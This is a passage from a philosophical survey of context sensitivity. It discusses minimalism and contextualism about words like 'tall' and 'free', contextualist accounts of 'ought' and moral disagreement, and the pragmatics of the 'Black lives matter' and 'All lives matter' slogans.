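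They add that contextualists face the same problem with "tall for a giraffe". One could measure a giraffe to the fleshy tip of its ear or to the end of the hairs, with its neck stretched or not, and before or after a bath. One could compare it with living giraffes, French giraffes or every giraffe that has ever lived. Minimalists may leave these questions to someone else if contextualists may.

In *Semantic Minimalism and Nonindexical Contextualism*, MacFarlane accepts that philosophers of language needn't answer such questions, but thinks Cappelen and Lepore have missed the real difficulty, that their view requires an answer to exist. If you were watching ants on the pavement, you might say of one, "That's a big one," and later, as it squeezed through a crack, "Boy, that ant is small." If a minimalist then asked whether the ant is big or small, the question would seem silly, and even "I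 don't know" would be the wrong reply. Yet "I don't know" should be a sensible reply if "big" always stood for a single property. Minimalists could say that ordinary speakers are confused about how "big" works. But contextualists could then say that speakers are equally confused when they report each other's use of "tall", and minimalists would lose the evidence from the tests.

The objection has less force against some moral words. Neither a union leader nor an employer would find it silly to be asked whether a wage settlement was just. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about what justice is, while hardly anyone has a theory of tallness, so it is much more natural to pass the question on for "just". "Free to leave" seems closer to "big". Many people would refuse to give a single answer if asked whether the drought families are free to leave, and would say that the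 law allows it but their income doesn't.

Minimal contents could exist without being useful, but Cappelen and Lepore say that they protect people against misunderstanding. Speakers and hearers often misjudge what the other knows or has in mind, and readers may know nothing about the writer's situation. In their example, a hearer who knows only the minimal content of "Osama bin Laden is tall" at least knows that the speaker is attributing tallness to bin Laden, and isn't talking about Sweden or pig ears. The hearer can use this to work out what else the speaker meant.

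Vicente and Martínez Manrique (2010), in *Semantic Minimalism*, note that Recanati has called minimal propositions "monsters" with no psychological reality. Cappelen and Lepore reply that his own theory has the same problem, since he identifies what a speaker says with what a normal interpreter would understand, and people often don't know what that is.

Pagin and Pelletier mention a sign in a lift at Stockholm University that tells passengers to press the alarm button if the lift "stops between two floors". Taken literally, this applies whenever the lift stops at the sixth floor, which is between the fifth and the seventh. The sign seems to have this literal content, but the content is so hard to notice that it is hard to believe passengers start from it when they work out what to do.

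Minimal content probably gives people something to fall back on, but it needn't be a complete proposition to do that. A hearer who knew only that the speaker was calling bin Laden tall by some standard could tell just as well that the speaker wasn't talking about Sweden or pig ears. Minimalists have a better reason for wanting complete propositions, which is that a single shared claim makes it easier to explain how people in very different situations can all say that Napoleon was short, and how others can repeat, accept or deny what they said.

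### Positions in between

Bach accepts a content that stays the same on every occasion but denies that it is always a complete proposition. The content of "Art is hungry" is complete, because Art can be hungry without being hungry for anything in particular. But Art has to be ready for something, and nobody could mean that he is just ready, so the content of "Art is ready" is only a fragment of a proposition, which Bach calls a propositional radical. The speaker means something more specific, which the hearer has to infer, but context does not complete the fragment itself. Bach also thinks that Cappelen and Lepore's formula doesn't help here, since "'Art is ready' is true if and only if Art is ready" is incomplete in exactly the same way as the original sentence.

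Emma Borg, another leading minimalist, agrees with Cappelen and Lepore that sentences have complete contents, but she defines context sensitivity by a rule instead of a list. Under this rule, Borg and Fisher explain, a word depends on context exactly when its dictionary entry or the grammar requires it. The set of such words could therefore grow with new linguistic evidence, though Borg expects it to stay small. Borg and Fisher also describe how a minimalist could treat Rowling's "I was set free" as containing a silent "from something" that is the same in every context. The sentence would then have a complete content but convey very little information.

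Borg also claims less than Cappelen and Lepore about what happens in people's heads. Competent speakers are able to work out the minimal content, but speakers don't always intend it and hearers don't always work it out. Borg uses minimal content to help decide what people must answer for, holding that speakers are strictly liable for the minimal content of their sentences and conversationally liable, to varying degrees, for the other things they convey. If the minimal content of "Everyone is free to leave" includes the prisoners, the minister is strictly liable for a falsehood on both days. Yet few people would blame the minister for that falsehood, and most would care much more about the misleading answer on Tuesday, for which the minister is conversationally liable.

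MacFarlane keeps the content complete and fixed but lets its truth vary. His niece Chiara is four and a half feet tall, which is well above average for a seven-year-old. If MacFarlane says "Chiara is tall", this seems true, but if her basketball coach says it while deciding who should play where, it seems false. On MacFarlane's view, both speakers express the same proposition, which is true or false only relative to a pair (*w*, *s*). The possible world *w* settles facts such as Chiara's height, and *s* is the standard for what counts as tall, which the speaker's conversation determines. The proposition is true at (*w*, *s*₁), where *s*₁ is the standard for seven-year-olds, and false at (*w*, *s*₂), where *s*₂ is the standard for the team.

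This view, which MacFarlane calls nonindexical contextualism, rejects the fourth premise of the argument about Pia's leaves, that two utterances with the same content about the same facts must be both true or both false. On this view, the question about the ant is flawed because it brings up two standards at once, which leaves the conversation with no one standard to apply. MacFarlane admits that the view comes close to radical contextualism. Borg and Fisher question theories of this kind because they find it unclear what property a word like "old" could stand for if the same typewriter can have it by one standard and lack it by another.

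### What the marchers share

Suppose a thousand people march through a city chanting "Everyone should be free." Some are thinking of relatives whom the police are holding without charge, and others of their debts. On Cappelen and Lepore's view, all of them say that everyone should be free, and a newspaper can accurately report this. Some also assert that the police should release their prisoners, and others that the government should cancel debts. The marchers share the thin content but may disagree about the rest of what they assert.

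On a contextualist view, the two groups may have said different things, just as the minister did on Monday and Tuesday, and have only the words in common. But if the crowd has gathered outside a police station to protest about the arrests, the occasion may be enough to give the chant the same content for everyone. Bach would say both groups share a content, though it may be only a fragment of a proposition. MacFarlane would say they share a complete proposition, which may be true by one group's standard and false by the other's.

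The organisers cannot tell from any of this whether the prisoners' families would support a campaign for debt relief. If the groups quarrel about it the next day, a minimalist can say that they still agree about something, while a contextualist may deny that they ever did.

The dispute matters more when an outsider reports the march. A hostile newspaper might print "Marchers say murderers should go free." The marchers would deny saying this. But if "everyone" means every person without exception, as minimalists hold, the thin content of the chant implies that murderers should be free. According to speech act pluralism, whether the marchers said so depends partly on the context of whoever reports the chant. Cappelen and Lepore also deny, as Pagin and Pelletier note, that there can be any systematic theory of what speakers say, so they have no general rule for deciding whether the newspaper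 or the marchers are right.

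## Whether "ought", "good" and "right" change content with context

The word "should" in the marchers' chant, "Everyone should be free", may, like "free", mean different things in different settings. If "should", "ought", "good" and "right" depend on context, two people could agree completely about what "free" or "equal" means and still say different things with the same moral sentence. Metaethical contextualism is the view that moral words express different contents depending on the standards or information relevant in the conversation.

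Contextualists usually begin with examples outside morality. In Björnsson's *Contextualism in Ethics* (2019), tourists planning a day at the beach say "The weather is good". Farmers thinking about their crops might correctly deny it on the same day in the same place. "Good" seems to mean roughly "such as to satisfy requirement R", and context determines R. For "a good knife", R is normally that the knife cuts and handles well, but a set designer may want one that looks right on stage.

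The content of "ought" also changes with context. "She ought to be here soon" is about what is likely. "To open the safe, Jill ought to use a Phillips screwdriver" is about what will work, and someone watching Jill struggle with the safe can just say "Jill ought to use a Phillips screwdriver." The speaker needn't want the safe open. Someone looking down on a man in a maze can truly say that he ought to turn left, because the exit is that way, and also that he ought to turn right, given what he knows.

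### Kratzer's account of "ought"

*A linguistic turn in the philosophy of normativity?* describes the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "ought" as the standard one in linguistics. In an early version, set out in *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean* (Kratzer 1977), what must happen is whatever follows logically from certain propositions, such as the rules of a house. But rules can conflict. If one rule says that the gate stays open all night and another says that it is locked at ten, then in classical logic everything follows from the two together, so the definition implies that everything must happen.

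The later version ranks possibilities instead. As Worsnip explains in *'Ought'-Contextualism Beyond the Parochial*, context supplies two things. One is a body of facts to hold fixed, the modal base, which leaves open a set W of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. The other is a set of standards S, the ordering source, which ranks those worlds by how well they satisfy the standards. If Best(W, S) is the set of top-ranked worlds, the rules are:

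- "A ought to φ" is true if and only if A φs in **every** world in Best(W, S).
- "A may φ" is true if and only if A φs in **at least one** world in Best(W, S).

Worsnip's sentence "You ought to pass the bread basket only to the right" is true if S is the etiquette of a formal British dinner, because you pass it to the right in all the best worlds. If S is morality, the sentence is false, because you pass it to the left in some of the best worlds. Some details are open to dispute. *Kratzer Semantics*, for example, argues that "good enough" should replace "best" in the rule for "ought".

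Worsnip thinks everyone should accept this much. A dictionary could list a moral "ought" and an "ought" of etiquette as separate senses, but it would need others for French etiquette, Roman law and the code of the Mafia. It is simpler to give "ought" one meaning and let context supply the standards. The controversial question is whether the content of "ought" still varies once we know the speaker is using it morally.

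### Ten miners and two shafts

The content of "ought" could vary with information, among other things. Ten miners are in one of two shafts, A or B, and the water is rising. An agent deciding what to do thinks the two shafts equally likely and has enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking the miners' shaft would save all ten, and blocking the other would drown them all. Leaving both open would half flood each shaft and drown only the deepest miner.

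*Metaethical Contextualism Defended* (Björnsson and Finlay 2010) takes the case from Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane and calculates the expected number of survivors. Blocking either shaft gives (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5 survivors, and blocking neither gives 1 × 9 = 9.

Advisor, who is standing beside Agent, has different evidence. It suggests that trying to block A would fail and cost one life wherever the miners are, and that leaving both shafts open would save everyone if they are in A but no one if they are in B. In another version, Physicist replaces Advisor. Physicist has discovered that the miners are in A, and otherwise agrees with Agent. The expected numbers of survivors are as follows.

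| Option | On Agent's information | On Advisor's information | On Physicist's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Block B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Block neither | 9 | 5 | 9 |

Agent seems right to conclude "I ought to leave both shafts open," and Advisor or Physicist seems right to say "You ought to block A."

Kratzer's rule gives these answers only if the ranking is chosen carefully. Suppose S ranks worlds by how many miners survive in them. Then in all the best worlds compatible with Agent's information, Agent blocks the shaft the miners are in. By the rule, Agent ought to block a shaft, which is bad advice for someone who doesn't know where the miners are. Worsnip notes that information can affect the ranking as well as the set of open possibilities. If S instead ranks worlds by how many miners Agent's action in them is *expected* to save, Agent leaves both shafts open in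 all the best worlds given Agent's information. Given Advisor's or Physicist's information, Agent blocks A in the best worlds.

Everyone in this story wants to save the miners, and only their information differs. Relativity to moral standards is a separate matter. A second agent with the same evidence might accept a rule against any option that is certain to kill someone. This agent would rank leaving both shafts open below a gamble on one of them, and so would say "We ought not to leave both open."

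Björnsson and Finlay hold that "ought" is relative to both information and standards. On their view, "A ought to φ" always expresses the proposition that, relative to information *i* and standard *s*, A ought to φ, where the context determines *i* and *s*.

### When a better-informed person says "No"

Kolodny and MacFarlane think the miners case is a problem for contextualism. Suppose Agent says, "I ought to leave both shafts open", and Physicist arrives unexpectedly and says, "No, you ought to block A." If Agent is talking about what to do given Agent's own information, the statement is true and Physicist has no grounds for denying it. Kolodny and MacFarlane propose instead that Agent and Physicist are talking about the same proposition, whose truth depends on the information of whoever is assessing it.

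A contextualist can answer part of this by letting *i* include more than the speaker's present information. People who are deliberating usually want to know what they ought to do given the best information they will have by the time they must act. If they were asking only about their present information, they would have no reason to look for more. On this reading, Physicist's news makes Agent's claim false, though Agent was reasonable to make it.

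But that can't be the whole answer, because "No, he ought to block A" still sounds right if Physicist is watching on closed-circuit television and has no way to reach Agent. It is also strange for an adviser to help by making a true remark false. Björnsson and Finlay argue that Agent cares about the miners, and about the truth of "ought" sentences only as a means to saving them. Once better information turns up, nobody has any use for the old claim, so people assess the claim that the same words would make with the new information.

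They argue that we do this elsewhere too. If someone says "I was told that Sally stole the money" and gets the reply "Yes, that's true, she did", the reply confirms that Sally stole the money, not that the speaker was told so. Assessment also shifts back once nobody needs advice. Suppose Agent leaves both shafts open, nine miners survive, and everyone learns that the miners were in A. At the debriefing, people can still say that Agent was quite right and did what he ought to have done, because they are now judging his decision by the information he had at the time.

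Relativists can reply that the people at the debriefing have chosen to assess the claim by Agent's information, and Björnsson and Finlay concede that the result may be a stalemate. Even then, the case doesn't refute contextualism. Both theories must explain why people use one body of information when they give advice and another when they assign blame.

### The problem of lost disagreement

Björnsson lists three attractions of relativity to standards: "good" and "ought" already vary this way outside morality, moral disagreements are deep enough to suggest that people's standards differ, and moral judgments tend to motivate the people who make them. Contextualism could explain the last because listeners normally assume that a speaker who says what ought to be done cares about the relevant standard.

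The best-known objection is that contextualism makes disagreement disappear. Björnsson and Finlay use the case of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery but believes that he ought to tell Jim's owner, Miss Watson. Readers think that he ought not to. Call Huck's moral standard Y and the readers' standard Z. The argument then runs:

1. If contextualism is right, Huck believes that he ought by standard Y to tell on Jim, and readers believe that it is not the case that he ought by standard Z to do so.
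2. Both beliefs can be true.
3. People disagree only if what they believe or say cannot all be true.
4. Huck and his readers disagree.

So contextualism is wrong about at least one side's belief. Most philosophers have found this convincing. In *Disagreement Lost and Found*, Finlay (2017) mentions an informal poll at a 2016 metaethics workshop and estimates that fewer than 5 percent of respondents had any sympathy for views of this kind.

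The comparison with "tall" makes the objection harder to dismiss. Björkholm (2025) observes in *Moral Disagreement and the Question Under Discussion* that two people arguing over whether a boy is tall will stop once they find that one meant tall for a twelve-year-old and the other meant tall for a grown man. But a conservative and a progressive who discover they use different tests for "wrong" will go on arguing about abortion.

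Contextualists could try to block the first premise by saying that both parties are talking about the standards of a group they both belong to. Silk (2017), in *Metaethical Contextualism*, explains why this is awkward. Suppose Alice says that Sally morally must give to charity, and Bert says that she needn't. If Alice means only that her own norms require it, she is in a position to say so, but Bert has no reason to object. If she means that the norms of some group require it, Bert can contradict her, but she would have to know what everyone else in the group thinks to be in a position to say it, and it seems that she doesn't.

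### Conflicting attitudes and shifting targets

Björnsson and Finlay reject the third premise. Following Charles Stevenson, they say people can disagree in attitude without holding contradictory beliefs. Accepting a moral standard partly means wanting people to live by it. Huck's standard commits him to favour turning in people who escape from slavery, and the readers' standard commits them to oppose it, so Huck and the readers are in conflict about what to do.

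Björnsson and Finlay apply their explanation of the miners case to why readers say that Huck's belief is *false*. Readers are not interested in what standard Y requires, so they assess the claim Huck's words would express if he were using standard Z. This also deals with a puzzle from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. "Huck believed that he ought to tell on Jim" seems true but "Huck knew that he ought to tell on Jim" seems false, even if Huck applied his standard correctly and had good grounds. Björnsson and Finlay say that a belief report describes Huck's outlook, while a knowledge report also assesses it, and readers assess it by their own standard. "Might" follows the same pattern, since Physicist can truly say that Agent believes the miners might be in B, but not that Agent knows it.

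McKenna, in *Disagreeing about 'ought'*, argues that the two halves of this defence don't fit together. If Frank says "I love haggis", Stephen can answer "No way! Haggis is disgusting", because their attitudes conflict. But "What you said is false. Haggis is disgusting" would be a bizarre answer. "Ought" allows this stronger reply. Suppose a rescuer with good evidence that a child is down well A says "I ought to go to well A". Someone with better evidence, watching on a screen, can say "What she said is false. She ought to go to well B." A conflict of attitudes would justify "No" but not "What she said is false", so McKenna concludes that the disagreement people are expressing can't be a conflict of attitudes.

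Björnsson and Finlay could point out that the shifting target gives the watcher a proposition to call false. McKenna replies that the shift would then be the explanation, rather than the conflict of attitudes. This is fair, but the account may not need a single mechanism. The conflict of attitudes could explain why the two are at odds, and the shift could explain what "false" applies to. The evidence about "false" was also thin in 2017, when Finlay reviewed the debate and knew of no survey that had asked whether "That's false" sounds right in moral disputes. Khoo had found in 2015 that people thought "That's false" was an inappropriate response to claims using the related word "might".

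Silk raises a more general problem for contextualists, who need to explain why "must" and "ought" regularly prompt a kind of denial that "I" does not. Someone who hears "I'm hungry" never replies "No, I'm not hungry", even though the speaker might have wanted company at lunch. Contextualists can appeal to the practical role of moral talk, but Silk thinks they have said too little about how that role leads to these denials.

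Conflict of attitude may not be enough for disagreement either. Björkholm reports an objection from the philosopher Teresa Marques. An intention to stop smoking conflicts with an intention to have a cigarette if one person has both, but if you intend to stop and your neighbour intends to smoke, you don't disagree about anything. The objection seems right about plans that concern only oneself, but it is less damaging to Björnsson and Finlay's account of morality, because accepting a moral standard also involves wanting others to comply with it.

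Other contextualists say that the parties disagree about language. On this view, which David Plunkett and Tim Sundell defend, the conservative and the progressive are negotiating over how to use "wrong". Finlay objects that such disagreements are about what to do. Suppose Jeremy tells John that one ought not to tell the truth to axe-wielding maniacs, while Immanuel tells Gottfried, in a separate conversation, that one ought to. Jeremy and Immanuel disagree about what to do when a maniac comes to the door, but neither need have any opinion about how the other should talk. Björkholm adds that a dispute about how people *ought* to use "wrong" is itself a normative dispute, so if the parties have different standards for using words, the contextualist again can't explain how they disagree.

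Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, gives a reason to think that disagreement about what to do matters whatever moral words mean. Two communities could use "ought" for different properties, neither of which depends on anyone's opinion. In the first community's sense, people ought to kill one person to save five, and in the second's they ought not to. Even if both communities knew every fact about both properties and always used their own word truly, they would still disagree about whether to kill the one, and learning more about the two languages wouldn't help them decide.

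### What people say about distant judges

If disagreement requires contents that can't both be true, as the third premise holds, we should also expect people who think that two parties disagree to think that at least one of them is mistaken.

*Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), by Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, reports six studies that asked participants whether one of two people who made opposite moral judgments must be wrong. Sometimes both people belonged to the participant's own culture, and sometimes one came from a very different culture or was an extraterrestrial. Participants tended to say that one must be wrong when both shared their culture, but were less inclined to say so as the cultures grew further apart. Joshua Knobe, one of the researchers, explains in the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) that the team expected people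 to become more relativist as they engaged with other perspectives. In a National Humanities Center comment that December, he added that a version in Singapore had shown the same pattern.

Younger children don't seem to make the distinction. In *Children's developing metaethical judgments*, 136 children aged four, six and nine saw two parties disagree about whether something was wrong. Only the nine-year-olds were more likely to say that both parties could be right when one was an extraterrestrial with different preferences and a different background.

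Participants may have thought that a human and an extraterrestrial were talking about different things, so these results don't yet show that people find *disagreement* without error. Justin Khoo and Knobe tested this in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics* by asking whether the two parties disagreed and whether at least one of them had to be incorrect. Participants were more willing to say that the parties disagreed than that one was incorrect. Björnsson reports that these participants still saw disagreement between people with radically different outlooks, even when they no longer insisted that one side was mistaken.

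This is evidence against the third premise, but it supports contextualism only modestly. Worsnip notes that answers about incorrectness were near the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not clearly deny that one party was mistaken. Those who did deny it may have thought that moral claims are neither true nor false, whereas contextualists say that both parties speak truly. The first set of studies also suggests that most people would expect one party to be wrong when two people from one society disagree about abortion, which is the case that matters most for politics. Björnsson mentions the possible explanation that people overlook differences in moral outlook until they become too large to ignore.

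### Contextualism without local standards

Worsnip thinks the real problem with contextualism is that it is "too liberal with truth". If "I ought to do it" means that the speaker's own standards require it, then anyone with sufficiently evil standards speaks truly when they say they ought to do evil things. This problem would remain even if contextualists found a perfect account of disagreement.

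The charge applies only to what Worsnip calls parochial contextualism, which always takes the relevant standards to be those that the speaker, or people around the speaker, actually accept. Most contextualists hold some version of this view. A minority are aspirational contextualists, who think that moral speakers intend to talk about whatever the objectively correct standards require. Speakers can intend this without knowing what those standards are, just as they can talk about the tallest person in Peru without knowing who it is. On this view, if the correct standards forbid slavery, Huck's belief that he ought to tell on Jim is false and contradicts what his readers believe, however sincerely he accepts standard Y.

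An aspirational view is still a form of contextualism because the relevant information can vary with context. Agent and Physicist may both be talking about what the correct morality requires, Agent given the evidence available in the mine and Physicist given the evidence from the helicopter. So contextualism about "ought" doesn't imply that morality depends on what anyone accepts.

However, Worsnip doesn't think every moral use is aspirational. People obviously use "ought" for local rules of etiquette or chess, and it would be odd if they couldn't do the same with local morality. An anthropologist may say that a widow in some village ought to marry her husband's brother, and mean only that the villagers' code requires it. Worsnip therefore proposes an ecumenical contextualism, on which the speaker's intention determines whether a use is parochial or aspirational. A murderer who says "By my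 lights, I ought to kill" may speak truly, but he speaks falsely if he claims that morality itself demands the killing.

This seems the most defensible of the three views, though it relies heavily on intentions that many speakers may not have. Someone who says at a dinner party that people ought to look after their parents has probably never considered whether the claim is about the local code or the correct one. The view leaves open whether objective standards exist. If none do, aspirational uses have nothing to refer to, and contextualists would have to explain how to interpret them.

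### Better than what?

Alastair Norcross thinks that context supplies an action to compare with. Norcross is a consequentialist, who judges acts by how good their results are, and holds that the basic moral facts are all comparisons between one available act and another. Ordinary moral words hide the comparison. In the book *Morality by Degrees*, and again in the replies to critics in Norcross's *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), they work like this:

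- An act is good if and only if it is better than the appropriate alternative.
- An act is right if and only if it is at least as good as the appropriate alternative.
- An act harms a person if and only if it leaves that person worse off than the appropriate alternative would have done.

Suppose a rescuer can bring ten people out of a burning building one at a time, at growing sacrifice and risk, and stops after nine. It sounds wrong to deny that this was good, but also a little wrong to call it good without qualification, since one person died who could have lived. Norcross holds that "The rescue was good" is true in a conversation that compares it with saving fewer people, and false in one that compares it with saving all ten.

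The account of harm works in the same way. Suppose a victim will suffer at level 100 if you do nothing, and you can press any button from 0 to 99 to set the level. You press 99. The victim suffers slightly less than if you had done nothing, yet almost anyone would say you harmed them. Norcross's explanation is that people discussing the case would hardly ever compare pressing 99 with doing nothing, since you could so easily have pressed 0.

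Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, objects that Norcross can't say in general which alternative is appropriate. The speaker, the audience and the agent may have different alternatives in mind. Mentioning an alternative isn't enough to make it appropriate. Otherwise a defence lawyer whose client had killed three people could truthfully call the killings a good deed just by pointing out that the client could have killed five. Nor is an alternative appropriate just because it's what people normally do, since they may normally be selfish. And if the appropriate alternative is the one that it would be *good* to consider, the definition of "good" is circular.

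Sinnott-Armstrong would keep the comparisons but give up the claim that context selects among them. It was good to save nine rather than eight, and bad to save nine rather than ten. Whether saving nine was simply good depends on which alternatives are really relevant, and he recommends suspending judgment about that.

Norcross replies that the two views are very close and that the difficulty about alternatives is an ordinary one. People who disagree about whether the basketball player Steve Nash is tall may only have different comparisons in mind, and the dispute ends once they say which comparison they mean. Likewise, people who disagree about whether saving seven out of ten was good may differ about what one can reasonably expect of a rescuer. A claim can be true as the speaker meant it but false as the hearer took it, and Norcross doesn't think a theory of moral language has to rule this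 out.

Norcross's remarks about speakers also suggest an answer to the lawyer. A speaker doesn't fully control what a remark conveys, because the audience's expectations matter too, and a jury expects people not to kill anyone. But this makes the truth of "He did a good deed" depend on the jury being decent, so the lawyer might be right in front of a violent gang that expected five deaths.

The comparison with Nash also brings back the problem of lost disagreement. People who disagree about what a rescuer owes to the tenth person keep disagreeing after they learn that their expectations differed, because the expectations are what they disagree about. Norcross recognises this and compares it to a dispute over how tall a professional player has to be. That dispute could persist too, though hardly anyone would care much about it.

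In *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, Kagan (2025) complains that Norcross sometimes rejects all claims about rightness and sometimes offers this account of them. These positions can be consistent if the account only describes how people talk and adds nothing to the basic moral facts. But people often want more than a comparison. If a potential donor asks "Should I give $1,000?", Sinnott-Armstrong would advise giving it rather than $100, but not rather than $10,000. Norcross can answer yes or no, but the donor will need to know what the gift is being compared with.

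## How a slogan comes to mean more than its words

Unlike a donor who asks "Should I give $1,000?", marchers who chant a slogan usually haven't said what question they are answering, and a listener who supplies a different one may hear something the marchers didn't mean. This is one of several explanations of the quarrel between "Black lives matter" and "All lives matter". The quarrel is odd because the two sentences don't conflict. If all lives matter, then Black lives do. Yet counter-protesters have carried placards with "Black" crossed out and "all" written in its place.

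"Black lives matter" became well known in 2013, after a jury acquitted George Zimmerman, who had shot and killed Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black teenager, the year before. Alicia Garza, one of the movement's founders, wrote on Facebook, "I love us. Our lives matter, Black lives matter." *Value-Based Protest Slogans* (Cherry, 2021) points out that Garza was writing to other Black people, some of whom had reacted to the verdict by asking why anyone was surprised. "All lives matter" began as a clumsy expression of support and soon became the slogan of people who opposed the movement.

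### Two senses of "matter"

In Slate's *How Did “All Lives Matter” Come to Oppose “Black Lives Matter”?* (2016), the philosopher Ian Olasov starts with the verb “matter.” Saying that something matters can mean that people ought to care about it or that they do care about it. Claims about rights have the same two uses. In one sense, enslaved people in the American colonies had a right not to be owned, which is one reason slavery was wrong, but in the other sense they had no such right, which is why other people could own them.

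On this account, people who say "Black lives matter" are saying what others ought to care about, because they think others don't care enough. Many who answer "All lives matter" accept the moral claim but believe society already lives up to it. So the two sides disagree about a fact that neither slogan mentions.

"Matter" passes one of the tests for ambiguity, since "Black lives matter, but in this city they don't matter" can be true. A contextualist might say instead that the word has one meaning and context supplies whom or what something matters to. Olasov doesn't think either account explains how the two sentences came to express disagreement. Someone who thinks that society already values Black lives could agree that they matter.

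### The unspoken question

Suppose two friends are working out how much cash they have between them, and one says, "I have $10." The other will assume the speaker has only $10. The speaker hasn't said so, but a cooperative person with $30 would have mentioned the rest. If the friends had been wondering whether either could pay a $10 taxi fare, the same words wouldn't suggest that the speaker had no more.

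In 2016 Rudy Giuliani, a former mayor of New York, called the claim that Black lives matter "inherently racist". Olasov, who gives the example of the friends adding up their cash, suggests that Giuliani, if sincere, was reasoning in the same way, assuming that a person who thought other lives mattered too would have said so. But that would follow only if Americans were trying to list everything that matters, and they were at least partly trying to point out problems that get too little attention.

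*The "All Lives Matter" response* (Keiser, 2021) develops this idea using the linguist Craige Roberts's account of the question under discussion, the often unspoken question that an utterance answers. Experiments support the general point. Zondervan and colleagues found in 2008 that people who heard "some pizzas were delivered" inferred that not all had arrived if the question was whether all had, but not if the question was whether any had.

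Suppose for simplicity that there are only two groups, Black people and everyone else. Then there are four possibilities: both groups' lives matter, only Black lives matter, only other lives matter, or no lives matter. A question sorts these possibilities into answers, and an assertion rules some of them out. "Black lives matter" always rules out the last two, but ruling them out completely answers only one of the questions below.

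| Question under discussion | Possible answers | What "Black lives matter" leaves open | What a hearer may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Black lives matter? | Yes; no | Yes | Nothing more |
| Which lives matter? | Both groups'; only Black lives; only other lives; none | Both groups'; only Black lives | Only Black lives matter |

"Black lives matter" fully answers the question "Do Black lives matter?", so the hearer has no reason to look for more. As an answer to "Which lives matter?", it leaves open whether other lives matter. A hearer who assumes that the speaker knows the full answer, and would have said "all lives" if that were the answer, will conclude that only Black lives matter. "All lives matter" contradicts that conclusion but not the slogan itself. Keiser therefore thinks people can use "All lives matter" as a correction only if they assume that the question was "Which lives matter?"

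Keiser gives two kinds of evidence that protesters are answering the other question, the first of which is stress. When people answer a "who", "what" or "which" question, they stress the words that answer it, so the reply to "Who ate the sweets?" is "*Xavier* ate the sweets." If protesters were telling people which lives matter, they should stress "Black" in their chants or underline it on their signs. Keiser reports that they usually don't, whereas supporters of "All lives matter" often stress or underline "all". This evidence comes from photographs, merchandise and image searches rather than a systematic count, so it is suggestive at best.

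The other evidence is the setting, since people rarely raise a question when they all accept the answer, and Keiser says that everyone accepts that all lives matter. But if everyone took that for granted, "Do Black lives matter?" would be as pointless to ask as "Do all lives matter?" Keiser, following Judith Butler, replies that many people accept the platitude in words while tolerating the killing of Black people, so their "all" in effect leaves Black people out, much as the minister's "everyone" left out the prisoners. A simpler reply, based on Olasov's distinction, is that everyone agrees that people ought to care about all lives, and the open question is whether they do.

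A change of question also can't produce the insulting interpretation by itself. The hearer must find it believable that the protesters don't care about anyone else. Degen, Leigh and colleagues compare the slogan to a pizza order in *A linguistic perspective*. If you ask for pepperoni, your friend won't conclude that you don't want cheese, because everyone assumes that a pizza has cheese. Similarly, a hearer who was sure that the protesters valued other lives wouldn't infer "only Black lives matter" from the slogan.

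Luvell Anderson, whose 2017 account Cherry summarises, offers two reasons why some hearers misinterpret the slogan. Some know too little about Black Americans' experience, such as the history of police brutality, to see why anyone would need to say it. They are like people who understand every word of a joke and still don't get it. Others are prejudiced and prefer an uncharitable interpretation even when a charitable one is available, so clearer wording would do little to change their minds.

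Many people have suggested clearer wording, usually "Black lives matter, too", which Anderson thinks is what the slogan means. Adding "too" would block the inference that only Black lives matter, but Keiser objects that the new wording answers "Which lives matter?", so protesters who used it would be accepting a change of subject. Degen and colleagues concede that hearers can be unsure which question a speaker has in mind, but they deny that Black people have to remove the doubt, since hearers normally work out the intended question for themselves. For example, a parent who is asked "Do you have any kids?" will usually say how many.

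### When changing the question does harm

Keiser argues that replying "All lives matter" is an epistemic injustice, a broad term for unfair treatment in matters of knowledge, understanding and communication. The reply misrepresents the first speaker's affirmation of Black lives as a denial that other lives have value. Anderson calls this illocutionary flipping, and a standard example is a man who treats a woman's "no" as consent. The reply also gives people a reason not to say "Black lives matter" again, because they can expect misunderstanding and perhaps hostility. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this kind of self-silencing testimonial smothering.

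Keiser thinks this change of question is unjust because it helps people avoid discussing how society treats Black people, but doesn't think every change of question is unjust. The change doesn't have to be deliberate, and Keiser suspects it usually isn't.

Olasov remembers people carrying "All Lives Matter" signs at a Black Lives Matter protest to support it. They didn't think anyone meant "only Black lives matter", so they weren't misrepresenting anyone. Keiser's argument doesn't apply to these protesters, because it is about people who use "All lives matter" as a correction.

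The case is harder when a woman in 2020 sees a "Black lives matter" sign in her neighbour's window, sincerely believes it excludes people, and says gently that all lives matter. She has misunderstood the sign and is correcting something her neighbour never said. According to Keiser, she has taken part in an injustice even if nobody should blame her for it.

This seems right about the overall pattern, but less clearly right about her remark. The neighbour may well take the sign down if fifty people say the same thing, but it is hard to see what lasting harm one person does if she says it, listens to an explanation and apologises. Keiser stresses that the injustice is systematic, which suggests the argument is mainly about the pattern.

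The claim about silencing also needs evidence. People had hardly stopped using "Black lives matter", which Olasov called "enormously successful" in 2016. There is some evidence about a related slogan, "Defund the police". Glass (2025), in *Moderate versus extreme interpretations of political slogans*, describes interviews with 28 people who joined a march on Washington in 2020. Five of them hesitated to say the slogan because others might think they wanted to abolish the police.

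### Taking sides and making demands

Even if the woman comes to understand that her neighbour never meant "only", she may still not want a "Black lives matter" sign in her own window, and her neighbour would probably still object to one that said "All lives matter". Olasov explains this by comparing "Meat is murder" with "It's morally wrong to eat meat". Someone who says "Meat is murder" also sides with the vegetarian movement and relies on its moral authority. People who use the rival slogans about lives likewise side with different groups and appeal to different authorities, even when they accept both sentences as true. At the early protest, "All Lives Matter" wasn't yet the other side's slogan, so the people carrying those signs weren't taking that side.

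In *Positive Propaganda and The Pragmatics of Protest*, Barnes thinks analysing the content of "Black lives matter" makes a protest look too much like a debate. If you tell someone to get off your toe, you are making a demand and claiming to be entitled to make it, not offering a premise for discussion. Barnes says this entitlement depends on who the speakers are, what they know from experience and their relation to the people they are addressing. It also depends on numbers, because a crowd repeating the same words has an authority that none of its members would have alone. People who answer "All lives matter" are refusing to recognise that authority.

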